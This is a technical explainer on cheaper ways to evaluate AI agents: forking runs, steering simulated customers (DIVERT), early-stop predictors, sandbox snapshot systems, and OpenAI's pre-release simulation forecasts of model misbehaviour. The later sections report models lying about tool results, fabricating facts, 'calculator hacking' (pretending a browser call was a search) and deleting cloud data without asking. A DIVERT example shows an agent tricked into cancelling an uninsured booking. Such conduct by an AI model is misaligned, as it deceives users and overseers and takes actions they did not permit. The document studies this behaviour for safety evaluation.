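Forking can reduce the cost of estimating an overall success rate only if the part of the run after the fork accounts for a larger share of the variance than of the cost. In the example, 64% of the variance arises after the fork. That is far more than the share of the cost if a continuation costs 10% of a full run, but about the same if it costs 63%, as a continuation from call 51 does with caching.

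Resampling helps most when a long, routine run has a short and uncertain ending. The final diagnoses that Gill and colleagues resampled come close to this for the weaker models, because rewriting one message takes little compute compared with repeating the interview. GPT-5.6-Terra's verdicts rarely changed, so W was close to zero and extra continuations would have added almost nothing.

Forking is also more attractive when the full runs already exist and their intermediate states are saved. Suppose an evaluator has 100 finished runs from the example and draws three more endings from the 90% point of each. The extra endings take as much compute as 30 full runs and lower the standard error from 5.0 to 3.6 points, while 30 more full runs would lower it only to 4.4. However, drawing even more endings from those 100 prefixes could not lower the standard error below 3.0 points, the error due to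 the prefixes.

In other cases full-run repeats are cheaper or just as good, and forking is worth paying for only to answer a different question, such as how one particular run would probably have ended. (Rare outcomes are a separate case, in which forking at several stages can save far more.)

### Steering simulated users towards failures

An evaluator looking for failures can also choose what happens after the fork. DIVERT, a system from IBM Research, does this for customer-service agents. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tests it on τ-bench, where an agent handles airline, retail or telecom requests from a customer played by a language model.

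DIVERT first runs some full conversations and saves the complete state before each customer message. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behavior most. It writes three alternatives that keep the customer's goal but challenge the agent in a new way. DIVERT replaces the original message with the alternative least similar to it and continues the conversation from the saved state.

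In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a flight but had no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly refused. DIVERT replaced the customer's message with one that supplied an insurance confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the booking, although the airline's record listed no insurance.

The researchers compared 12 full conversations per task with 8 full conversations plus 4 branches, and added the parts of DIVERT one at a time. GPT-OSS-120B played both the agent and the customer. The last column is the average number of tasks per domain with at least one failure.

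| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with ordinary replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with replies written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, using the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching without steering found failures in fewer tasks than full conversations did. The variance formula suggests this is because four of the 12 conversations reused an old beginning, which left fewer independent ones. Counting failures per token also overstates the benefit of branching, since several failures can come from the same bad start. Adding steering more than made up for the lost variety, but branching then found failures in only three more tasks than full conversations did.

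On airline tasks, DIVERT reduced the agent's generated tokens per conversation by 19.6%, from 4,069 to 3,273. Choosing the fork and writing the alternatives took about 430 tokens per branch, fewer than were saved on simulating the customer. Failures per token rose by 19%. If savings were similar in all three domains, shorter branches would explain a rise of only about 7%, so most of the increase probably came from branches failing more often.

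These figures count only generated tokens, not the re-reading. A branch skips the early turns, which have the shortest contexts, so the proportional saving on reading would tend to be smaller than the saving on generation. Caching could help, because a branch begins with the same text as its parent. Nakash and colleagues found that such shared beginnings made up 35 to 58% of tokens with branching and about 0.5% with separate full conversations. They didn't measure how much money or time this saved.

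V(h) weights the environment's responses by how often they occur, but DIVERT is designed to pick unusual ones, so the failure rate among its steered branches differs from the rate across customers in normal use. Suppose 2% of customers send an unusual message, and the agent fails 60% of the time after that message and 10% of the time after an ordinary one. The natural failure rate is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11%, but a test that always inserts the unusual message will give 60%.

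A language-model judge found that 25% of steered messages and 28% of ordinary simulated messages strayed from the customer's task, so steering doesn't seem to push customers off topic. But a message can fit the task and still be very rare, so the failure rate among steered branches may differ from the natural rate. To recover the natural rate, an evaluator would have to weight each branch by how much more or less often its message occurs in ordinary conversations than under steering, which is difficult when the message is the least similar of three. It is simpler to use steering to find a failure, then draw unsteered continuations from the same point to see how often it happens.

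### Predicting the ending instead

A trained predictor can replace continuations and uses less compute. One example is Precog-RM, a small neural network that Gill and colleagues built to tell successful runs from failed ones. It compares an unfinished run with a few finished successes and failures on the same task, and estimates the probability of success from which group the run resembles more.

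Precog-RM stops a run early only if it is confident enough that the run will succeed or that it will fail. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which saved 20% of all steps, and its predictions for the stopped runs were right 84% of the time. On BFCLv3, a test of multi-step tool use, it stopped 37% of runs, which saved 16% of steps, and its predictions were right 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74% on τ²-bench and 77% on BFCLv3. If the stated probabilities were reliable, accuracy would be at least as high as the threshold, so the predictor was somewhat overconfident.

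On AgentClinic, the medical benchmark, the predictor's predictions were close to chance. However, it abstained more often there, stopping only 25% of runs at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 69% on τ²-bench and 56% on BFCLv3.

The researchers then used Precog-RM to reduce the compute needed for training. They trained Qwen3-8B on retail tasks from τ²-bench with a method that runs each task 16 times and rewards each run relative to the others. When Precog-RM stopped a run, its prediction served as the reward. Before training, the model solved 20.8% of the test tasks. The table shows the share it solved after training, averaged over three repetitions of the training.

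| Setting | Training compute saved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | none | 35.0% |
| Threshold 0.8, 4 of every 16 runs always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Threshold 0.8, example runs collected beforehand | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Threshold 0.7, example runs collected beforehand | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Gill and colleagues say performance stayed near the baseline with the 47.3% saving, because the average of 31.9% is within one standard deviation (3.6 points) of the baseline's 35.0%. With only three repetitions, this is weak evidence that performance is equal, and the drop in the average is still about a fifth of the improvement from training. The saving also doesn't count the 16 example runs per task, which a different, larger model had produced.

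Training can tolerate some wrong rewards, but an evaluation needs an accurate average success rate. In a replay of finished training runs at a threshold of 0.8, the predictions put that average about 4 points too low. This bias is nearly as large as the standard error of 100 full runs in the earlier example, and more runs would not remove it. The predictor also needs training on similar tasks. On a benchmark absent from its training, it ranked runs no better than the same network with random weights, and often worse. It transferred much better to new agent models on benchmarks that were in its training.

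An evaluator can correct the bias by randomly choosing some runs before they start and letting them finish regardless of the prediction. The evaluator then adds the average of outcome minus prediction in those runs to the average prediction over all runs. Runs in which the predictor abstained also finish, but they can't be used for this correction because they are the hardest to predict.

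## Restoring the environment at the fork

Running a continuation to its real ending avoids a predictor's errors, but it estimates V(h) only if the continuation starts in the state the original run had reached. The context is easy to copy because it is text, but the environment is harder to copy because much of it exists only in the memory of running programs or on other people's machines.

### What has to match

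DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent debugging a web application. Before it tries a fix, the agent has installed packages, started two servers, logged in to a staging service and reproduced the bug in a browser. A fork at that point has to reproduce all of the following:

- Files, including source code, installed packages, configuration, caches and temporary files.
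- Process memory, which holds whatever the running programs have loaded or computed.
- Open connections between programs or to other machines. Each end keeps its own record of the exchange, so a copy of one end may be unable to continue it.
- The shell session, with its current directory, exported variables, activated environments and background jobs.
- Databases, whether they run on the same machine or elsewhere.
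- The clock, which determines whether a login has expired and which scheduled jobs have run.
- The agent software's own memory, such as counters or a task list that it keeps outside the model's context.

The shell session is easy to overlook. Most sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents run commands, open a new terminal for every command, so an exported variable is lost before the next one. DAPLab's software keeps one session alive across saves. This was harder than the developers expected because an interactive shell depends on its terminal device, which also has to survive the restore.

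When the agent program runs inside the sandbox, its memory and the sandbox's files can be restored to different points in the run. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes "a" to a file and later appends "b". If the restored files date from after the second action and the program's memory from before it, the program appends "b" again and the file reads "abb". The paper's system for saving and restoring sandboxes prevents this by storing the model's earlier responses. Until the restored program has caught up with the files, the system answers its repeated requests from the stored responses and does not execute the actions again.

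### Files without the running process

Suppose the coding agent is fixing a web application. It started a server in the background at step 12, and the evaluator forks the run at step 30 but restores only the files. The agent's next command requests a page, and the connection fails because no server is running. The context shows the server starting and never stopping, so the agent may conclude that its last edit crashed the server and undo a correct fix. Or it may use a few of its 30 remaining steps to restart the server. In both cases the success share falls because of a problem the original run didn't have.

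Wu and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps. They took 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark that an agent had solved in an undisturbed run, and crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each. With a live model, the agent solved every task when it restarted from the beginning, but only 34% when the conversation and files were restored without the processes. Since every restart succeeded, the agent was close to certain to solve these tasks, and nearly the whole drop must come from the missing state. An evaluator who forked runs this way would estimate an average success probability of about 0.34 for prefixes whose true probability was near 1.

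Re-executing the recorded actions after the restore did better on the same tasks, at 48%. The live model apparently detected that something was missing and made further changes while trying to repair it.

Whether restoring files and conversation is enough depends on the kind of task. In larger tests with recorded actions, it was enough for 28% of Terminal-Bench runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 42% of runs by another agent, iFlow-cli. It was enough for all SWE-bench runs. Agents that repair code rarely leave a process running that a later step needs, and grading is based mainly on the final patch. Restoring the files may therefore be enough for a coding agent that hasn't started a server.

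### Replay, snapshot and reversal

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, describe three ways of returning to an intermediate state.

To replay a prefix, the evaluator restores the clean starting environment and executes the recorded actions again in order, without calling the model. Replay therefore uses machine time but no tokens. The time depends on the number of steps and how long each one takes. If the prefix includes a twenty-minute build, every replay takes at least twenty minutes.

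*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) timed replay for agents searching for code fixes on SWE-bench Verified. A restore took 14.2 seconds on average, with 51% of that time spent re-executing actions and 45% spent restarting the agent's worker program and reloading its indexes. At that speed, 20 continuations from one prefix would need about five minutes of replay, which would cost less than a cent at Anthropic's session price. Replay takes much longer when the evaluator forks at many points. Running one continuation after each of the first 59 steps of a run requires replaying 1 + 2 + … + 59 = 1,770 steps.

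Replay fails when the same actions don't lead to the same state. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) lists several causes: the order in which the operating system schedules processes, communication between processes, the current time and external systems. For example, installing a package during replay may fetch a newer version than the original run did. Replay also repeats effects on the outside world, so if the agent sent an email at step 10, every replay that includes that step sends it again.

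A snapshot stores the state itself. A larger state takes longer to load, but a state of the same size loads as quickly after 500 steps as after 5. Xu and colleagues tested CRIU, a Linux tool that writes the memory of running processes to disk. Saving and restoring took 0.06 seconds for a process with almost no data in memory and 1.45 seconds for one with 2 GB. Each snapshot also takes up storage. Snapshots fail when part of the state is on another machine or when the tool misses something on the local machine.

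Reversal needs an undo action for every action, and usually some information saved in advance, such as a copy of a database row that the agent later deletes. The amount of work depends on the number of actions to undo, so going back one step takes little work however long the run has been. But many actions have no inverse. Xu and colleagues mention file deletion, network traffic and time-sensitive actions, and conclude that reversal doesn't work as a general method. Reversal also changes the one existing environment instead of creating copies, so twenty continuations would have to run one after another, and the evaluator would have to undo each before starting the next.

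### How systems take snapshots

Copying a whole disk for every snapshot would be slow, so most systems use copy-on-write. The original and the copy share their data until one of them changes it, and only the changed part takes up new space. Linux's OverlayFS does this with layers. Existing files sit in read-only layers beneath one writable layer, and the first change to a file copies it into the writable layer. The system takes a snapshot by making the writable layer read-only and adding an empty writable layer above it, and restores the snapshot by returning to the earlier stack of layers.

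Standard OverlayFS can't change its layers while programs have files open. Dong and colleagues extended it to allow this, and their version switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds. Crab uses ZFS, a file system that has built-in snapshots and tracks changes in blocks of data. Its snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Saving memory usually takes longer. CRIU writes out the contents of memory along with the list of processes and their open files. After a first full dump, it can save just the parts of memory that have changed. However, simultaneous dumps compete for the disk. When Wu and colleagues ran 64 dumps of 1 GB at once, the dumps took 47 seconds.

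Keeping the copy in memory is faster. Unix systems have an operation, also called fork, that creates a second process sharing the first one's memory by copy-on-write. Unix fork copies only one thread, so a program that relies on several threads can crash or freeze in the copy. DeltaBox avoids this by having the agent's worker program shut down its extra threads before each save and by keeping network connections in a separate process. If other threads or child processes are still running, DeltaBox uses CRIU instead.

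A virtual-machine snapshot covers an entire simulated computer, including its operating system. It captures more than the other methods but also copies a lot that the task never uses. Dong and colleagues measured two systems of this kind that save only the changes since the last snapshot. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore, and CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. In Xu and colleagues' test, an Amazon cloud machine that wasn't built for this purpose took 353 seconds in total to save and restore.

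All these systems save between actions, when no command is halfway through, so that the saved files and memory match. They can do much of this work while the agent waits for the model's next response, which avoids most of the delay.

### Five systems compared

Besides DeltaBox and Crab, three recent systems save running processes as well as files. *Waypoint* (DAPLab, 2026) combines OverlayFS with CRIU and preserves the terminal session. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines local snapshots with reversal for remote databases. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a running container, a kind of lightweight sandbox, without administrator rights. It runs the container on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel and can therefore access all the operating-system state.

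| System | State it saves | Measured time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files in the task's repository, agent's worker process | 10.8 ms to save; 1.9 ms to restore from memory, 9.3 ms with CRIU | Tree search on SWE-bench Verified |
| Crab | Sandbox files and processes | Saving takes 0.1 s at the median and 1.0 s at the 99th percentile | Crash recovery on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench |
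| Planarian | Sandbox files and processes, supported changes to a remote database | Adds 1–3% to task time | System administration, software builds, databases, games |
| Waypoint | Files, processes, terminal session | 0.4 s to save and restore with little data, 1.8 s with 2 GB of memory | Terminal-Bench |
| TimeTravelContainer | Files, processes, internal network | 1.0 s and 3.0 s to fork | Chip-design tools |

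The times come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. TimeTravelContainer's forks copied a chip-design program that was using 5.0 or 8.8 GB of memory. Saving the program's work to disk, starting a new copy and loading the work took 86.5 seconds at 5.0 GB and 185.7 seconds at 8.8 GB.

DeltaBox's speed matters most in tree search, where the agent returns to an earlier state after almost every step. In Dong and colleagues' tests, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. An evaluator estimating V(h) restores once per continuation, and the continuation may then run for many minutes, so restoring the complete state matters more than restoring it a second faster. DeltaBox runs all its branches in one virtual machine and doesn't save files outside the task's repository, so if one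 continuation installs a system-wide package, it may still be there for the others.

Start-up time matters when the continuations are short and the program is slow to load. Guo, Zhang and colleagues used their system for an agent that repairs chip layouts and needs a fresh copy of a layout program for each candidate. Ten rounds of repair on their largest layout took 23.7 hours when they relaunched the program for each candidate and 2.5 hours when they forked it.

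Memory may be a tighter limit when 20 continuations run side by side. Six separate copies of the 5 GB program used 27.9 GB after some editing, while six forked copies used 12.2 GB because they still shared most of their data. If memory use kept growing at the same rate per copy, 20 separate copies would need about 91 GB and 20 forked copies about 31 GB.

An evaluator who doesn't know in advance where to fork needs a restorable state after every step. Crab reduces the overhead by checking which files and processes each turn has changed and saving only those. Depending on the agent, 70 to 87% of turns needed no save. Crab missed no changes in the 2,063 turns that Wu and colleagues labelled by hand.

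DAPLab also offers StateFork, an interface that lets the same agent run on Waypoint, Docker, virtual machines and other systems. DAPLab used it to compare tree search on Terminal-Bench across several of these systems. Picking the best of 20 independent attempts solved just under 30% of tasks in over two hours. Tree search with Docker, which saved only files, did about as well. With Waypoint, it reached that level in under ten minutes and then went higher. A combination of Podman, another container system, with CRIU saved files and memory but lost the terminal session, and did worse than Docker. DAPLab blames slower saves and the agent's confusion over the missing session. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes, but it suggests that saving more of the state isn't always better if something important is still missing.

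Systems built to help agents recover from mistakes also have to be adjusted for evaluation. After going back to an earlier state, Planarian keeps the agent's context and adds a description of the earlier attempts. In a Mario game, this helped the agent score 15 times as high as it did without the system. But a continuation that starts with this description has a different prefix from the original run, and probably a better chance of success. To estimate V(h), the evaluator has to restore the original context without the description.

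### When saving is impractical

Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if nobody can save its state at an arbitrary step and load it again. Their example is a coding agent in a Docker container. They argue that CRIU can't reliably preserve shared memory or communication between processes there, and that restored background processes may get new IDs and lose their links to the processes that started them. Because replay is also unreliable, they looked for search methods that don't return to an earlier state.

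At each step, their agent proposed several actions. A trained model, the critic, estimated each action's chance of leading to success, and the agent executed only the most promising one. They also ran each task several times and used the critic to choose one of the finished runs. On a sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a fine-tuned Qwen model solved 22.8% on its own and 44.1% with both methods and ten runs per task.

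These methods improve an agent's results and don't measure V(h), but evaluators can also sample the agent's next action, which requires only the context. Even when the environment can't be copied, they can estimate how often the agent would run the tests at step 30 and how often it would submit its fix untested. Without a copy of the environment, they can't continue the run from each choice to see how it ends, so they have to repeat full runs or use a trained predictor.

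Docker now looks like a weaker example than it did in 2025. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues saved files and processes after every turn, using ZFS and CRIU, and recovered 100% of runs on both benchmarks. Those tests re-executed recorded actions on tasks the agents had already solved, so they don't cover every program an agent might start. Still, most ordinary command-line work seems possible to save, and the definition now fits remote services better than containers.

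### What no local snapshot holds

A snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include external websites, accounts or databases, so restoring it doesn't undo changes to them. If one continuation cancels a real booking, the next finds it already cancelled, and the results depend on the order in which the continuations ran. Emails also stay sent after a restore. This is consistent with the prefix for emails sent before the fork, but not for those sent after it, and 20 continuations may send 20 of them.

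Connections and logins can fail after a restore even when the remote service hasn't changed. Xu and colleagues point out that a restored connection no longer matches the state at the other end, such as login tokens and the contents of a web page. A snapshot restored a day later may contain an expired login, so the agent gets an error it would not have seen in the original run. Evaluators can run the continuations promptly or renew the login before the agent resumes.

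Some remote operations are harmless to repeat. Dong and colleagues include language model calls and package downloads in this group, and their system sends them again. Writing to a remote database, however, requires support from outside the sandbox.

Planarian provides this help by passing the agent's database requests through its own software. Before a change, it stores the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows are new or different. It saves the change and its undo information in a single transaction, so one can't be saved without the other. To roll back, it undoes the changes, starting with the latest. In tests on 50 database tasks, requests took 1.3 times as long, but the total time, including snapshots and rollback, rose by only 3%.

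This approach has limits that affect an estimate. Planarian rejects any request it can't undo, so the agent gets a refusal instead of a result. The evaluator should apply the same restriction in the full runs, or their environment will differ from that of the continuations. Undoing changes also works for only one continuation at a time, so Planarian cuts forked sandboxes off from the database unless the service can branch its data, as Neon and Dolt can. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent sees.

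Other agents are also part of the environment. If they take part in the same test, the evaluator has to save their contexts and memory at the same moment and restore them together. The evaluator can't do this with people or other companies' agents. Xu and colleagues discuss hiding an agent's tentative changes from everyone else until it has settled on one branch. This protects the others but also prevents them from reacting, and their reactions partly determine V(h). Evaluators can replace a service that nobody can copy with a test version or a language model that simulates it.

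### The same distribution, not the same run

The restored environment only has to return each possible result with the same probability as the original would have, so that P(o | h, u) in the formula for V(h) stays the same. A continuation can therefore differ from the original run. New process numbers or timestamps don't matter unless the agent or one of its programs acts on them.

Restoring an exact memory snapshot can keep the continuations from being independent, because the snapshot includes the internal state of any random-number generator in the saved programs. If a simulated customer uses such a generator to choose replies, all 20 continuations may begin with the same random draws. Evaluators can prevent this by giving each generator a new seed after every restore.

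Replay can give a valid estimate without reproducing the state exactly if the evaluator makes a separate replay for each continuation and keeps only the replays whose results match the record. Hidden parts of the environment may still differ from the original, but their states occur with the right probabilities given the recorded history, because the agent chose its actions based on that history alone.

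Suppose 10% of runs with the same record have a damaged build cache that has not yet affected any result. The chance of success is 0.20 with the damaged cache and 0.75 without it. Continuations from a snapshot estimate one of these two values, depending on whether the original run's cache was damaged. Continuations from matching replays estimate the average, 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.695. Snapshots are therefore right for estimating how this particular run would have ended, and replays are right for estimating how runs with this record usually end. When replays are compared with the record, harmless differences such as timestamps have to be ignored, or hardly any replay will match.

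### Testing the restored state

A first check that needs no model calls is to restore a snapshot, run the next few recorded actions and compare the results with the record. It would reveal a missing server at the first request. Guo, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their layout-repair agent and found that forked and newly started copies of the program gave the same layouts, error reports and verdicts.

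Matching results over a few steps don't rule out a difference that appears later. A fuller test forks ordinary runs without changing anything:

1. Choose the runs before they start, so that their outcomes can't influence the choice.
2. Save each run at the planned fork point, then let it finish.
3. Restore the saved state with the original context and settings, and run one or more continuations.
4. Compare the success rate of the continuations with that of the original runs.

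The original runs serve as full-run repeats. The two rates should agree because averaging V(h) over unselected prefixes gives the full-run success rate. Runs that end before the fork point have no state to restore there, so the evaluator can leave them out of both groups.

Each continuation has the same prefix as one of the original runs, so the luck of the prefix cancels out in the comparison. With M runs and n continuations of each, the variance of the difference between the two rates is

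W(1 + 1/n)/M,

where W is again the average of V(h)(1 − V(h)). For the earlier agent whose V(h) was 0.2 or 0.8, W is 0.16. A hundred runs with one continuation each then give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Comparing those continuations with a separate set of 100 full runs would give 7.1 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop at the usual 5% significance level takes about 250 runs with one continuation each, or about 160 with four each.

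Large faults show up in far fewer runs than small ones. With the files-only restore that Wu and colleagues tested, ten continuations of tasks that the agent nearly always solves would produce three or four successes instead of ten. But the test tasks have to resemble those in the real evaluation. The same restore would probably pass on SWE-bench, where losing the running processes rarely matters.

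Saving can also change the original run. To check for this in their game experiments, where saving may alter the timing of the game's frames, Guo, Chen and colleagues included an agent whose state they saved after every step but which could not return to a saved state. It scored higher than an agent without saving. In time-sensitive environments, the evaluator therefore also needs some full runs without saving. Otherwise the original runs and the continuations could agree with each other while both differ from the agent's normal performance.

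Success rates can also be equal because errors cancel out, such as when a restore makes some tasks easier and others harder. Evaluators can look for such errors by comparing the number of steps after the fork, how often each ending occurs, and how often the first command after the fork returns an error.

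## Replacing live tools with simulated ones

Sometimes an evaluator has the record of a run but cannot resume it in its original environment. The machine may be gone, or the agent may have been working on live systems where a new continuation could do real damage. Another language model can then simulate the tools. Given the agent's command and the history so far, it writes the reply that the real tool might have given.

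In the formula for V(h), simulating the tools replaces P(o | h, u), the probability of each result in the real environment, with the probability that the simulator writes it. The estimate is still right if the two probabilities agree, or if they differ only in ways that don't affect how the run ends.

OpenAI has tested the approach on a large scale to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the same harm that the forecast is meant to help prevent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next response. Their main study stops there, so it estimates how often a behavior appears in that response, not how longer runs end. A separate test on coding agents, with simulated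 tools, comes closer to continuing a run to its end.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and remove the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next response to each of these prefixes, in an environment similar to the live service.
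3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and calculate the share of responses it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the results.

Each prefix gets only one continuation, so the method gives almost no information about V(h) at any particular prefix. One continuation per prefix is the best use of the budget for estimating an average over many prefixes, because the prefixes already exist and reaching them takes no extra compute. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

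The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the results mainly describe chat. The graders looked for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as misstating what a tool returned.

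OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a revised set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so both sets were blind. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

The table shows five of the 20 categories, chosen to include good and bad forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

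| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got 7 right (54%). Three of its six misses were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe response on the test, so it predicted no change. For large changes across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

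It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but repeating the last model's rates would also produce a high correlation, because some behaviors are always far more common than others.

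For GPT-5.4, the simulation had no overall advantage over the simple forecast of no change. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates change most, and an evaluator doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

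The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, implying that the problem would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The method did better on the same behavior in an earlier release. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search in step 3 would have found it before that model came out.

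Very rare behaviors are out of reach. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. (Copying runs at successive stages is one way to reach such outcomes.)

### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the prefixes come from conversations with an older model, or because the simulated environment differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 write new responses in its own real conversations. In that check the prefixes are right, so any systematic difference from the real rate must come from the environment. The two errors multiply:

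forecast / actual = (forecast / same-model rate) × (same-model rate / actual).

Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the same-model rate is 25 and the actual rate is 50. The older prefixes then account for a factor of 0.8 and the environment for a factor of 0.5, so the forecast is 0.4 times the actual rate. If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment alone must therefore have made the calculator-hacking rate at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. If so, the error is weak evidence of how well a language model can simulate tools.

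This same-model check resembles the earlier test, which forked ordinary runs without changing anything, and it also needs enough cases. If a behavior appears k₁ times in one sample and k₂ times in the other, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a standard error of about √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂). With ten cases in each sample, the measured ratio will fall between about 0.48 and 2.1 nine times out of ten, even if the true rates are equal.

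OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this calculation to judge a later version of the simulation. When GPT-5.5 rewrote responses in its own ChatGPT conversations, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with chance. For deception and similar behaviors, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain.

OpenAI now compares two simulations on the same kind of prefixes, one with the old model and one with the new. If the simulated environment halves both models' rates, the ratio between them doesn't change. But the error doesn't cancel if the environment affects one model more than the other, for example because only the new model tries to use a missing tool. OpenAI also couldn't complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making its forecasts to compare them fairly with real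 traffic.

The older prefixes did little harm in the GPT-5.4 study, probably because people used the two models in similar ways a few months apart. Prefixes from a different time and setting give less accurate estimates. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) started from about 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's version of this test, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

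Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected to agents as for the rest. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six, so the two presumably use different measures. A separate statistical test also found the agent-related forecasts significantly worse, which makes sense, since two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. (Histories that the tested agent did not produce raise further problems.)

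### Simulated tools for a coding agent

For the test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex runs from OpenAI employees for which the full state of the code was still available. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5, the next model, redid the final turn of each while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. A turn here lasts until the agent reports back to the user, so it can include many tool calls.

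The simulator had four kinds of help:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can give the same reply. If the call is similar, it can adapt the reply.
- **The code as it was at the time.** A container held the right version of the project, including files that the version-control system wasn't tracking. The simulator could run commands there for real if they didn't need a network or other outside state.
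- **A database of past calls and replies.** These came from other conversations and showed what each tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

The method therefore combines real execution with simulation. Most commands that read or test code can run on the restored files, and the language model simulates whatever a snapshot of the project doesn't contain, such as a reply from a cloud service.

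The researchers measured realism with a discriminator based on GPT-5.4. It was given the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picked the simulated version by mistake, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. The win rate was 11.6% at first and 49.5% with all four kinds of help.

A win rate depends on the discriminator as well as the simulator. Over eight rounds, the researchers had agents alternately improve the prompts of both, which makes the test harder to pass than a single fixed prompt would. Still, a stronger model may notice things that GPT-5.4 misses. Two later tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, and simulated turns won 42% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent and 42.6% with GPT-6 Astra. The agents and tasks also changed, so the discriminator may not be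 the only reason for the lower rates.

Comparisons with real behavior test the simulation more directly. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex turns with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behavior matched the real ones "just about, within error bars," according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size in its real internal traffic. Some of the prefixes came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation didn't depend entirely on the older model's conversations.

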